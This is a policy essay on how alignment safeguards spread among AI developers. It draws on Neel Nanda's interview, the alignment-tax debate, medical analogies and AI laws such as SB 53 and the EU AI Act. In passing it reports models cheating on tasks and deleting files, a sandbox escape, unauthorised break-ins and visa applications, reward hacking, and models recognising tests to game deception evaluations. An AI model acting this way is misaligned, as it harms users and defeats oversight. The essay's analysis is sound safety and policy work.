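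To show why building a method into a model is difficult, Nanda used the example of a version of Claude that Anthropic once released as a demonstration. Researchers had strengthened the model's internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which made it bring up the bridge constantly. Nanda imagined doing the same to Google's Gemini with a feature for being ethical. This would need almost no extra computing, but someone would have to change code that many teams use and that engineers have tuned to run the model as fast as possible. Each team would have to check whether the change affected its work, and some would object just because it might. A separate program that reads the model's finished text meets much less resistance, while a change to the model's basic architecture requires agreement from nearly everybody.

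In Rogers's terms, these are mostly questions of relative advantage, compatibility and complexity. They also help explain why an audit tool like the activation oracle could come into use within weeks. Researchers can run it on a copy of the model without changing the code that serves users.

According to Nanda, nobody at a large company has the job of looking for everything it has failed to do. Many useful safety measures have no opponents, but without a safety team to push them they would happen very late or never. His account contradicts a common picture of AI companies, in which a few executives weigh up every available method and adopt the ones worth having. He used to assume that if a change was good for the company, somebody would already be making it, but he now thinks this is badly wrong.

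People who want a safeguard adopted can help by writing the code themselves, because engineers who have no time to build it may accept finished code. It also helps if the method serves a purpose that other teams care about today. A company might start monitoring its models' chains of thought because reward hacking annoys customers, and later extend the same monitor to watch for deception. Nanda would rather ask for an addition to a system that already runs than for a new component.

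### Methods that arrive with a new employee

According to Nanda, insiders have a much better chance than outsiders of getting a method used. They know which tests the product teams trust, including some that aren't public, and they can try the method on the real model. He advises outsiders to focus on a company's safety team and give it enough evidence to justify developing the method further. He praises Redwood Research and METR for talking to people at the companies throughout a project instead of presenting them with a finished paper.

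Some outside researchers later join frontier companies. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, said that Nanda had mentored about 50 researchers in four years and that around seven of them now did important work at these companies. One former trainee, Arthur Conmy, runs the Google DeepMind team that tries to turn interpretability research into tools for production models. Nanda was an early member of Anthropic's interpretability team before he moved to Google DeepMind. His career may partly explain why the two companies' interpretability teams have made such similar choices.

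If methods spread through the people who know them, they will reach the companies where those people want to work. A researcher who cares about deception will usually prefer a company that has colleagues working on it and managers who listen. Nanda thinks that a few people with the right temperament could do a great deal of good at a less interested company, but that most would achieve little there. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. At a company like that, an outside researcher with a promising result may have nobody to send it to. I suggested earlier that a frontier developer needs only one employee to notice a method, but that employee also needs time to build it and somebody to build it with. Hiring could therefore cause developers to use different safeguards for years, even though they can all read the same papers.

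According to Wiblin, Beth Barnes, who founded METR, doubts that technical researchers who join a large company can do much to steer it, because they spend their days on research, and influencing management takes different skills. Nanda partly agreed, saying that most people who improve safety at Google DeepMind do it by producing good research and code for a few senior colleagues who deal with the rest of the organisation.

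These accounts are plausible, but interviews can't establish how much each factor matters. Nanda knows one company well and leads a team whose value depends on the claim that safety teams make a difference. He also probably knows more about the methods that were considered than about those nobody brought to him. Engineers who turn down a method may say it was too slow when they mainly doubted that it worked. The interviews about English surgery had the same weakness. The seven trainees at frontier companies are evidence that people move, but not that companies used their methods as a result. To test that, one could list the alignment methods that academics published in a given year and check whether a company was more likely to use a method after hiring one of its inventors. Even then, a company might have hired the inventor because it had already decided to use the method.

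### The dispute over the alignment tax

Nanda's view that a method should be useful today puts him on one side of an argument about the alignment tax, which is what a developer gives up by using a method. People who work on alignment used to assume that the tax would nearly always be positive. Some now argue that it can be negative. A method might make a model so much more useful that every developer, including those that don't care about safety, adopts it for commercial reasons.

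Their best example is learning from human feedback. A model that has only learned to continue text is awkward to use, and human feedback makes it follow instructions as well as making it less likely to produce something toxic. Every leading developer adopted some form of it, and no law or campaign was necessary. Nanda goes as far as to say that safety research that doesn't improve a model's capabilities a little is probably bad research, since its purpose is to make models do what people want. (He makes an exception for work such as evaluations, which helps in a different way.)

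One reply is that human feedback combines two goals that a company could separate, since raters can reward a model for being helpful, for being harmless, or for both. Helpfulness attracts customers, but a model that refuses dangerous requests will also refuse some innocent ones, and customers complain. The spread of human feedback therefore shows that developers will adopt the profitable part unaided, but it is little evidence that they would adopt the other. Some critics add that the method removes only the misbehaviour that raters can recognise. If so, it might do harm by making a product look safe enough to sell more widely while less visible problems remain. Defenders answer that removing the recognisable misbehaviour is still worthwhile, because a model with no such training would explain how to build a weapon to anyone who asked.

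Another reply is that the company could have used the time for something else. Suppose a month of an engineering team's work on some alignment method would make a product 2 percent better, while a month of work directly on capabilities would make it 5 percent better. A company that chooses the alignment method improves its product but gives up a further 3 percentage points of improvement.

Nanda thinks alignment researchers have reason to work on a method even if it is profitable, though others object that companies will adopt such methods anyway. From what he has seen, companies act late and in a hurry, and they choose the most familiar fix, which is to add training examples of the right behaviour. He expects this fix to fail for deception. A better method has a chance only if someone has prepared and tested it before the problem becomes urgent.

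The opposing side argues that, without rules that bind everyone, only careful companies would adopt the methods that slow development. Even a small lag would grow, because more capable models attract more investment and speed up further research. Each new finding that another safeguard is necessary would slow the careful companies again, but not their rivals. Alignment research would eventually have helped a reckless company take the lead.

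How worrying this is depends on how much development time the safeguards take. Suppose two developers start level, and one spends 10 percent of its development time on extra safeguards. After a year it is 1.2 months behind. If METR's trend in task length holds, its rival's model can then handle tasks about 26 percent longer. If the safeguards take only 1 percent of development time, the difference is a little over 2 percent, which customers would hardly notice. These figures leave out compounding, which would make both gaps larger.

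So far, there is little sign of careful companies falling behind. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models took the first seven places in Gray Swan's test, also sell some of the most capable models. It therefore seems unlikely that safeguards are ruinously expensive, although rich companies may be able to afford both good safeguards and fast development.

The lack of careful companies that have fallen behind doesn't refute the argument, though, because a company can become less careful before its safeguards set it back, and then nobody observes the harm they would have done. The weakened promises to pause look like an example of this. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said that they want the option of slowing down or pausing, but only if their competitors stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify.

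A company can also lose business through caution that doesn't slow it down. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic forfeited a Pentagon contract when it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A restriction on customers isn't an alignment method, but the incentive is the same because the cautious developer loses business and another supplier can take the contract.

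Research also makes safeguards cheaper, so the argument is weakest where it assumes that research mostly adds to the list of safeguards a careful company has to pay for. Inoculation prompting, for example, replaced an expensive repair of training environments with one extra sentence in a prompt, at least for a while. A method that costs 1 percent and works as well as one that costs 10 percent helps careful companies keep up and makes other companies more likely to copy them.

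Both sides are probably right about different methods. Human feedback spread because buyers could tell the difference. Safeguards against weapons misuse don't benefit ordinary customers and occasionally cause mistaken refusals, so it isn't surprising that FAR.AI found such large differences between developers there. Those differences are a particular problem because someone intent on misuse can choose the least protected model. The cheating results are harder for the optimists to explain. An agent that deletes a colleague's files to finish a task is a worse product, and every developer would like to sell a better one. Yet at least two companies had models on the market that cheated in more than half of Gray Swan's runs. Commercial incentives evidently don't make every developer solve a problem at the same time. The solution may be hard to carry out, customers may not notice the cheating until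 later, or the companies with good solutions may not have explained them to anyone.

### Competition and secrecy

Doctors rarely lose patients to other doctors by prescribing a better heart drug. Other doctors can prescribe the same drug, an insurer or a national health service usually pays for it, and the patient is better off. When doctors delay, their reasons, such as habit and lack of time, mostly have nothing to do with competition. Programmes that speed up adoption in medicine can therefore concentrate on reminding, training and persuading doctors. These methods would not address the reason for delay at an AI company that has held back a safeguard because of what its competitors might do.

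The closest medical parallel to adopting a safeguard against misuse is probably declining to prescribe an unnecessary drug. A doctor who refuses to prescribe antibiotics for a cold may lose the patient to one who will, and the benefit of refusing, slower growth of resistant bacteria, goes mainly to other people. Similarly, a developer that adopts a safeguard may lose users to one that does not, and the benefit goes mainly to others. The history of attempts to reduce unnecessary prescribing would therefore be a better guide to whether developers will adopt such safeguards than the history of new drugs.

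Medicine and AI also differ in who gains when a discovery spreads. A drug company wants every hospital to use its product and pays sales representatives to visit doctors. Alignment methods have no equivalent sales force, because a frontier developer gains nothing directly when a rival uses its method, and loses an advantage if the method also improves the product. Until the paper on inoculation prompting appeared, other companies with the same problem as Anthropic had to find their own remedy or do without. The makers of clotting factor were just as secretive about heat treatment. They resemble AI developers more closely than doctors do, because they were manufacturers competing on a product.

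The Singapore Consensus suggests that competing AI developers could still cooperate on safety. Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but share safety information and work together on standards, since an accident anywhere makes people afraid to fly. The paper lists risk evaluations, risk-management standards and ways to verify commitments among the things that AI developers could share with little disadvantage to themselves. It excludes sensitive intellectual property, which covers a good deal. A training method can reveal a lot about how a company builds its models, especially if it makes them more useful, while a test for dangerous capabilities reveals little. Developers will probably converge on tests and monitors sooner than on training methods, even when a training method would do more good.

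Public comparisons may help by making differences visible to customers. The Future of Life Institute says it publishes its index partly to put reputational pressure on companies. This has some precedent in the blood industry, where companies copied each other's donor screening once customers could see it. But a low-ranked company learns only that it is behind, and it can't look up how the leaders did it. A company at the bottom of Gray Swan's list could hire people from OpenAI, develop its own method, or train its next model on scenarios that resemble the test, as Anthropic did with its honeypots. Gray Swan makes the last option harder by keeping its scenarios private so that they don't end up in training data, but a company that knows roughly what they are like can still write similar ones.

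## What the law requires of drug makers, doctors and AI developers

A public ranking can embarrass a company with weak safeguards, but the company doesn't have to improve them unless a law requires it. People who want such laws often cite medicine as a heavily regulated field. Its laws are strict for drug makers but lenient for the doctors who prescribe the drugs. The long delays in adopting treatments arose mostly among doctors and hospitals, after trials had shown that the treatments worked.

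### Strict with makers, lenient with doctors

Since 1938, an American company that wants to sell a new drug has had to show that the drug is safe, and since 1962 that it works. Evidence that it works usually has to come from controlled trials. The FDA can reject the drug, and selling it anyway is a crime.

The FDA approves a drug for particular uses, which appear on its label. A doctor can legally prescribe it off-label, meaning for any other use, without anyone's permission, but the manufacturer can't promote those uses. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006) estimated that 21 percent of American prescriptions for common drugs in 2001 were off-label, and that nearly three-quarters of those had little or no scientific support.

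Off-label prescribing can speed up adoption. American doctors could give dexamethasone to Covid-19 patients as soon as they heard about the RECOVERY trial, because the FDA had approved the drug decades earlier for other illnesses. They could also prescribe hydroxychloroquine, which didn't work against Covid-19. The approval system didn't require them to start using dexamethasone or to stop using hydroxychloroquine.

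Other rules limit doctors, but few push them to adopt new treatments quickly. A licensing board can strike off a dangerous doctor, but it doesn't check who still prescribes an older heart drug. Insurers can refuse to pay for a treatment. Patients can sue for malpractice, but courts largely judge a doctor by what other doctors do. Under the Bolam test, from a 1957 English ruling, a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports the decision. Since 1997 that opinion has also had to be logically defensible. A doctor who keeps to an old treatment is fairly safe from a lawsuit while plenty of colleagues do the same. Lawsuits therefore give doctors little reason to adopt a new treatment at first, and more once most of them have switched. Harvard's malpractice insurer did press for safer anaesthesia before it was standard practice, but it was trying to reduce its own claims.

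England comes closer to requiring adoption. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges whether treatments are worth their cost. When it recommends one in a technology appraisal, the NHS normally has to make funding available within three months. No doctor is obliged to prescribe the treatment, however, and NICE's broader clinical guidelines don't require the NHS to fund what they recommend. Sheldon and colleagues (2004) tracked the effects of early NICE guidance and found that practice changed in some cases and not in others. Change was more likely when the profession supported the guidance, the evidence was convincing and there were no unfunded costs.

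Drug approval thus keeps unproven treatments away from patients but does little to bring proven ones to them, so the lack of an approval system for AI is no reason to expect alignment methods to spread more slowly than drugs. Approval could still help alignment methods spread, because a frontier developer both makes the model and decides which methods to use on it. A strict rule for makers would therefore bind the people who decide on adoption, which it mostly doesn't do in medicine.

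### Five sets of rules for AI developers

Three American states, the European Union and the White House now have rules or agreements for frontier developers:

| | Whom it covers | Main duties | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; report incidents within 15 days | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
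| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours; register with the state | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a framework; report incidents; pay for a yearly outside audit | January 2027, audits from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
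| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Test models; reduce serious risks; report serious incidents; keep models secure | August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Form a safety team; hire an outside auditor; set minimum internal controls | Deadlines on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None |

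California's law was the first of the three state laws to take effect. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), concerns catastrophic risk, which is the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing something like a cyberattack or theft without human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control. In its framework, a large developer has to describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model reaches one, and how it uses outside assessors. About every three months, the developer also sends the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. Only the state's Attorney General can sue under the law.

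New York borrowed most of this for its RAISE Act. The final version, signed in March 2026, also created an oversight office that can write further regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office's first full-time employee was announced only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The state's Attorney General set up a separate enforcement unit in November, and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

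Illinois added the audit requirement, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes as a significant new duty with no equivalent in California or New York. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that it was dropped during months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry. Congress could still override all three state laws, and the Trump administration prefers a single federal standard.

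The European rules cover more models and carry much larger fines. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, a fine of 3 percent of revenue would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million. Developers can show compliance by following a Code of Practice published in July 2025. Meta refused to sign it but is still bound by the Act.

In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, AI companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to stop their AI tools from hacking into systems (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The agreement had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since accepted. By 31 December, each will form an internal safety team, hire an auditor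 and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

### Plans, reports and audits

None of these rules requires a particular alignment method. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it approaches "applying mitigations", but the developer chooses the mitigations. The European code is more detailed and gives examples of safeguards, including filtering training data, monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and making its chain of thought more transparent. A developer can choose other safeguards that suit the risk.

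Legislators have considered more specific rules. SB 1047, a Californian bill that preceded SB 53, would have required extensive testing and a way to shut a model down, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The governor vetoed it over fears that it would make California less competitive. In September 2026, New York's governor said that her state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch", according to Spangler. A requirement to be able to stop a model is easier to write into law than a requirement to train it well.

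A good reason to leave alignment methods out of legislation is that they can become outdated before a law takes effect. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and it takes effect 18 months later. At its recent pace, Anthropic releases about nine models in that time. A law written in 2025 might well have required developers to train their models on imitation honeypots, which Anthropic replaced with a better method within one or two releases.

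The state laws can still affect adoption, because they make a company's promises enforceable. If a developer's framework commits it to running a monitor on its internal agents and it doesn't run one, California can fine it. But a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. It can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. This rule would not have prevented companies from abandoning their promises to pause, but it would have made them publish a justification.

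States also have difficulty finding out whether companies keep their promises. ARI, an American advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to check. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents the same law more favourably, as a first step that gathers evidence for later regulation. Both descriptions are accurate, but evidence that comes mainly from companies' own reports has the same weakness as Ontario's checklist figures, which nobody audited.

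The Illinois audits should help with this from 2028. The auditors will check whether a company follows its own framework, so their findings will depend on what it contains. An auditor could have caught Anthropic's accidental training on its models' reasoning if the company's framework had committed to avoiding it.

The White House accord's audits have the most ambitious aim, which is to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. That is close to asking whether a model is aligned. But nobody has a test that can settle the question for a model that may recognise when it is being tested. A company that ignores its auditor also faces no penalty, so these audits are the least enforceable.

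### What companies had already promised

Most of what the states require was already common among leading developers. METR's comparison of company safety policies, which began with three companies, covered twelve by December 2025. All twelve companies' policies included safeguards for models in use and some form of internal or external oversight. Nine companies set conditions for holding back a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Seven said they would test models in a way that didn't underestimate their abilities.

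In SB 53, California's legislature described published frameworks as an industry best practice that major developers had set up voluntarily. Developers can meet the law's requirement for a report on each new model by publishing a system card, as several already did. Similarly, when American anaesthetists' national standards required certain equipment, most hospitals already had it. Such rules bring the slowest developers closer to the rest and make it harder for the others to lower their standards, but they don't require anything new of the leaders.

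The law did add some requirements. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul or afterwards, twenty companies agreed to publish safety policies, but eight of them hadn't done so by December 2025. Any of the eight that the law covers must now publish one. The voluntary policies also concentrated on dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons or hacking. Only Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI listed misalignment or loss of control among the threats they covered, although some others listed related threats, such as a model copying itself. California now requires large developers to explain how they manage the risk that a model gets round oversight inside the company.

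But a written policy isn't strong evidence of good practice. xAI was one of the three companies that covered loss of control, yet it did badly on the Future of Life Institute's index and Gray Swan's test.

The mandatory reports will also fill few of the gaps in the history of alignment methods. A developer has to summarise its risk assessments, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. It doesn't have to list its training methods or say when it began to use them, and it can remove trade secrets from what it publishes.

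### Side effects and AI incidents

Drug makers in the United States have to report a side effect to the FDA within 15 days if it is serious and isn't on the label. A single case is enough to require a report, even if the company doubts that the drug caused it. Doctors and patients can also report directly, but Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that typically 94 percent of side effects went unreported.

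California also gives AI developers 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, but far fewer events count. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and a person is hurt or killed as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model and a person is hurt or killed.
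- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

Most of the failures that developers disclosed in 2026 would probably not have qualified as reportable incidents. When Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems during security tests, nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. Accidental training on a model's reasoning isn't on the list. OpenAI's sandbox escape comes closer, but a lawyer could argue that the model hadn't deceived anyone or that the risk wasn't catastrophic. An AI developer can therefore have a serious warning of future trouble without having to report it to the state, whereas a drug manufacturer would have to report a single unexpected hospitalization caused by its drug.

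The federal government may ask for more. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, and that this prompted the first action by the White House's AI task force. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes a planned reporting system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The system would cover many more events than the state laws do. But the task force didn't discuss any new laws at its first official meeting in October, so it isn't clear what would happen to a company that didn't report a problem.

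Medicine and AI also differ in who reports harm. A doctor who sees a patient fall ill doesn't work for the drug's manufacturer and has little reason to protect it. Members of the public can report AI incidents to California, but they see only their own conversations. The developer has records of everything the model did, so it is best placed to report an incident, but it also has the most to lose. The state laws partly make up for this by protecting employees who report problems. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois also gives employees confidential channels for reporting.

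Other developers will learn little from the reports. The FDA publishes side-effect reports in a searchable public database, but California exempts its incident reports from public-records law and will publish only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027. New York's summaries start in 2028. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use, which would help regulators but not rival developers. The secrecy hinders adoption, because developers have moved fastest after failures they saw for themselves. A detailed account of a rival's failure might persuade a company to adopt a safeguard before it had a failure of its own.

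Even a good reporting system can miss a common harm. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a randomised trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Doctors' reports had not settled whether the drug was responsible, since many older patients have heart attacks anyway. AI incident reports will probably have a similar bias towards bizarre events. A visa application from a test model gets attention, but slightly worse work on safety research is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in a model's performance.

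Regulators also have different powers once they know about a problem. The FDA can withdraw its approval, although companies often act first, as Merck did. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. California's law allows fines but gives no power to take a model off the market. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off for everyone within minutes, much faster than a company can recall pills, but once it has published the weights, nobody can recall them.

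### Should AI models need approval before release?

In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to the US Senate that an agency should license the most capable AI models. Under such a system, a developer, like a drug maker, would have to convince a regulator that its product was safe enough before releasing it.

Supporters of requiring approval before sale want to shift the burden of proof to developers. A regulator could have made Anthropic wait when Apollo Research's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 proved inconclusive. The requirement would also bind every developer that wanted to sell in the country, so a careful company would no longer lose ground to a careless one by running such tests. It might also spread alignment methods. After 1962, American drug companies couldn't sell a new drug without controlled trials, so nobody had to persuade them one by one to run them. If a regulator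 demanded evidence that a model rarely deceives its users, developers would look hard for methods that could produce that evidence.

Critics doubt that the drug model fits AI. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) points out that the product is hard to define, that nobody can put reliable probabilities on the harms, and that responsibility is spread over many companies. A drug also does nothing until someone takes it, whereas several of the 2026 incidents happened inside companies or during tests, before any release. A regulator that acted only at release would have been too late for those. The cost of an application could also keep out smaller companies, and developers abroad could continue to publish model weights that anyone can download.

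The most important objection for adoption is that requiring approval would slow improvements to safeguards. The FDA aims to decide on a standard application for a new drug within ten months of accepting it for review. A review that long for Claude Opus 4.5 would have left people using Sonnet 4.5, with its weaker training against misbehaviour, for most of another year. Companies might also delay small fixes to avoid filing a new application.

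Drug regulators have found ways to reduce this problem. An American manufacturer can strengthen the warning on a drug's label as soon as it notifies the FDA, without waiting for approval. Since 2022 the FDA has had explicit legal authority to approve a plan of future changes to a medical device in advance, which is useful for devices that contain AI. An AI regulator could review a monitor or filter after the developer has added it. Changes to training are harder to exempt from prior review, because training that fixes one behaviour can alter others, and the regulator would have to rely on the company's claim that the new version was safer.

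The United States has so far chosen early testing without requiring approval for release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the government signed agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A presidential order in June set up a voluntary 30-day window in which security agencies can examine models with strong hacking abilities. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the order gives the government no power to approve or block a release. Thirty days is still about half the usual gap between Anthropic's releases, and several times as long as the UK AI Security Institute had with Opus 4.5.

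Approval would probably work best for safeguards against misuse. Testers can attack a model and measure how often it helps with something dangerous, and FAR.AI has shown that such tests separate strong safeguards from weak ones. A minimum standard would also apply to the least careful developer, which matters most for misuse. Making approval depend on a test for deception would be much riskier. The FDA can insist on trials that count deaths, but an AI regulator would have only surrogate measures. If a developer's income depended on passing, the developer would have a strong incentive to train its models on scenarios like the test, and the regulator might certify the models that were best at recognising a test.
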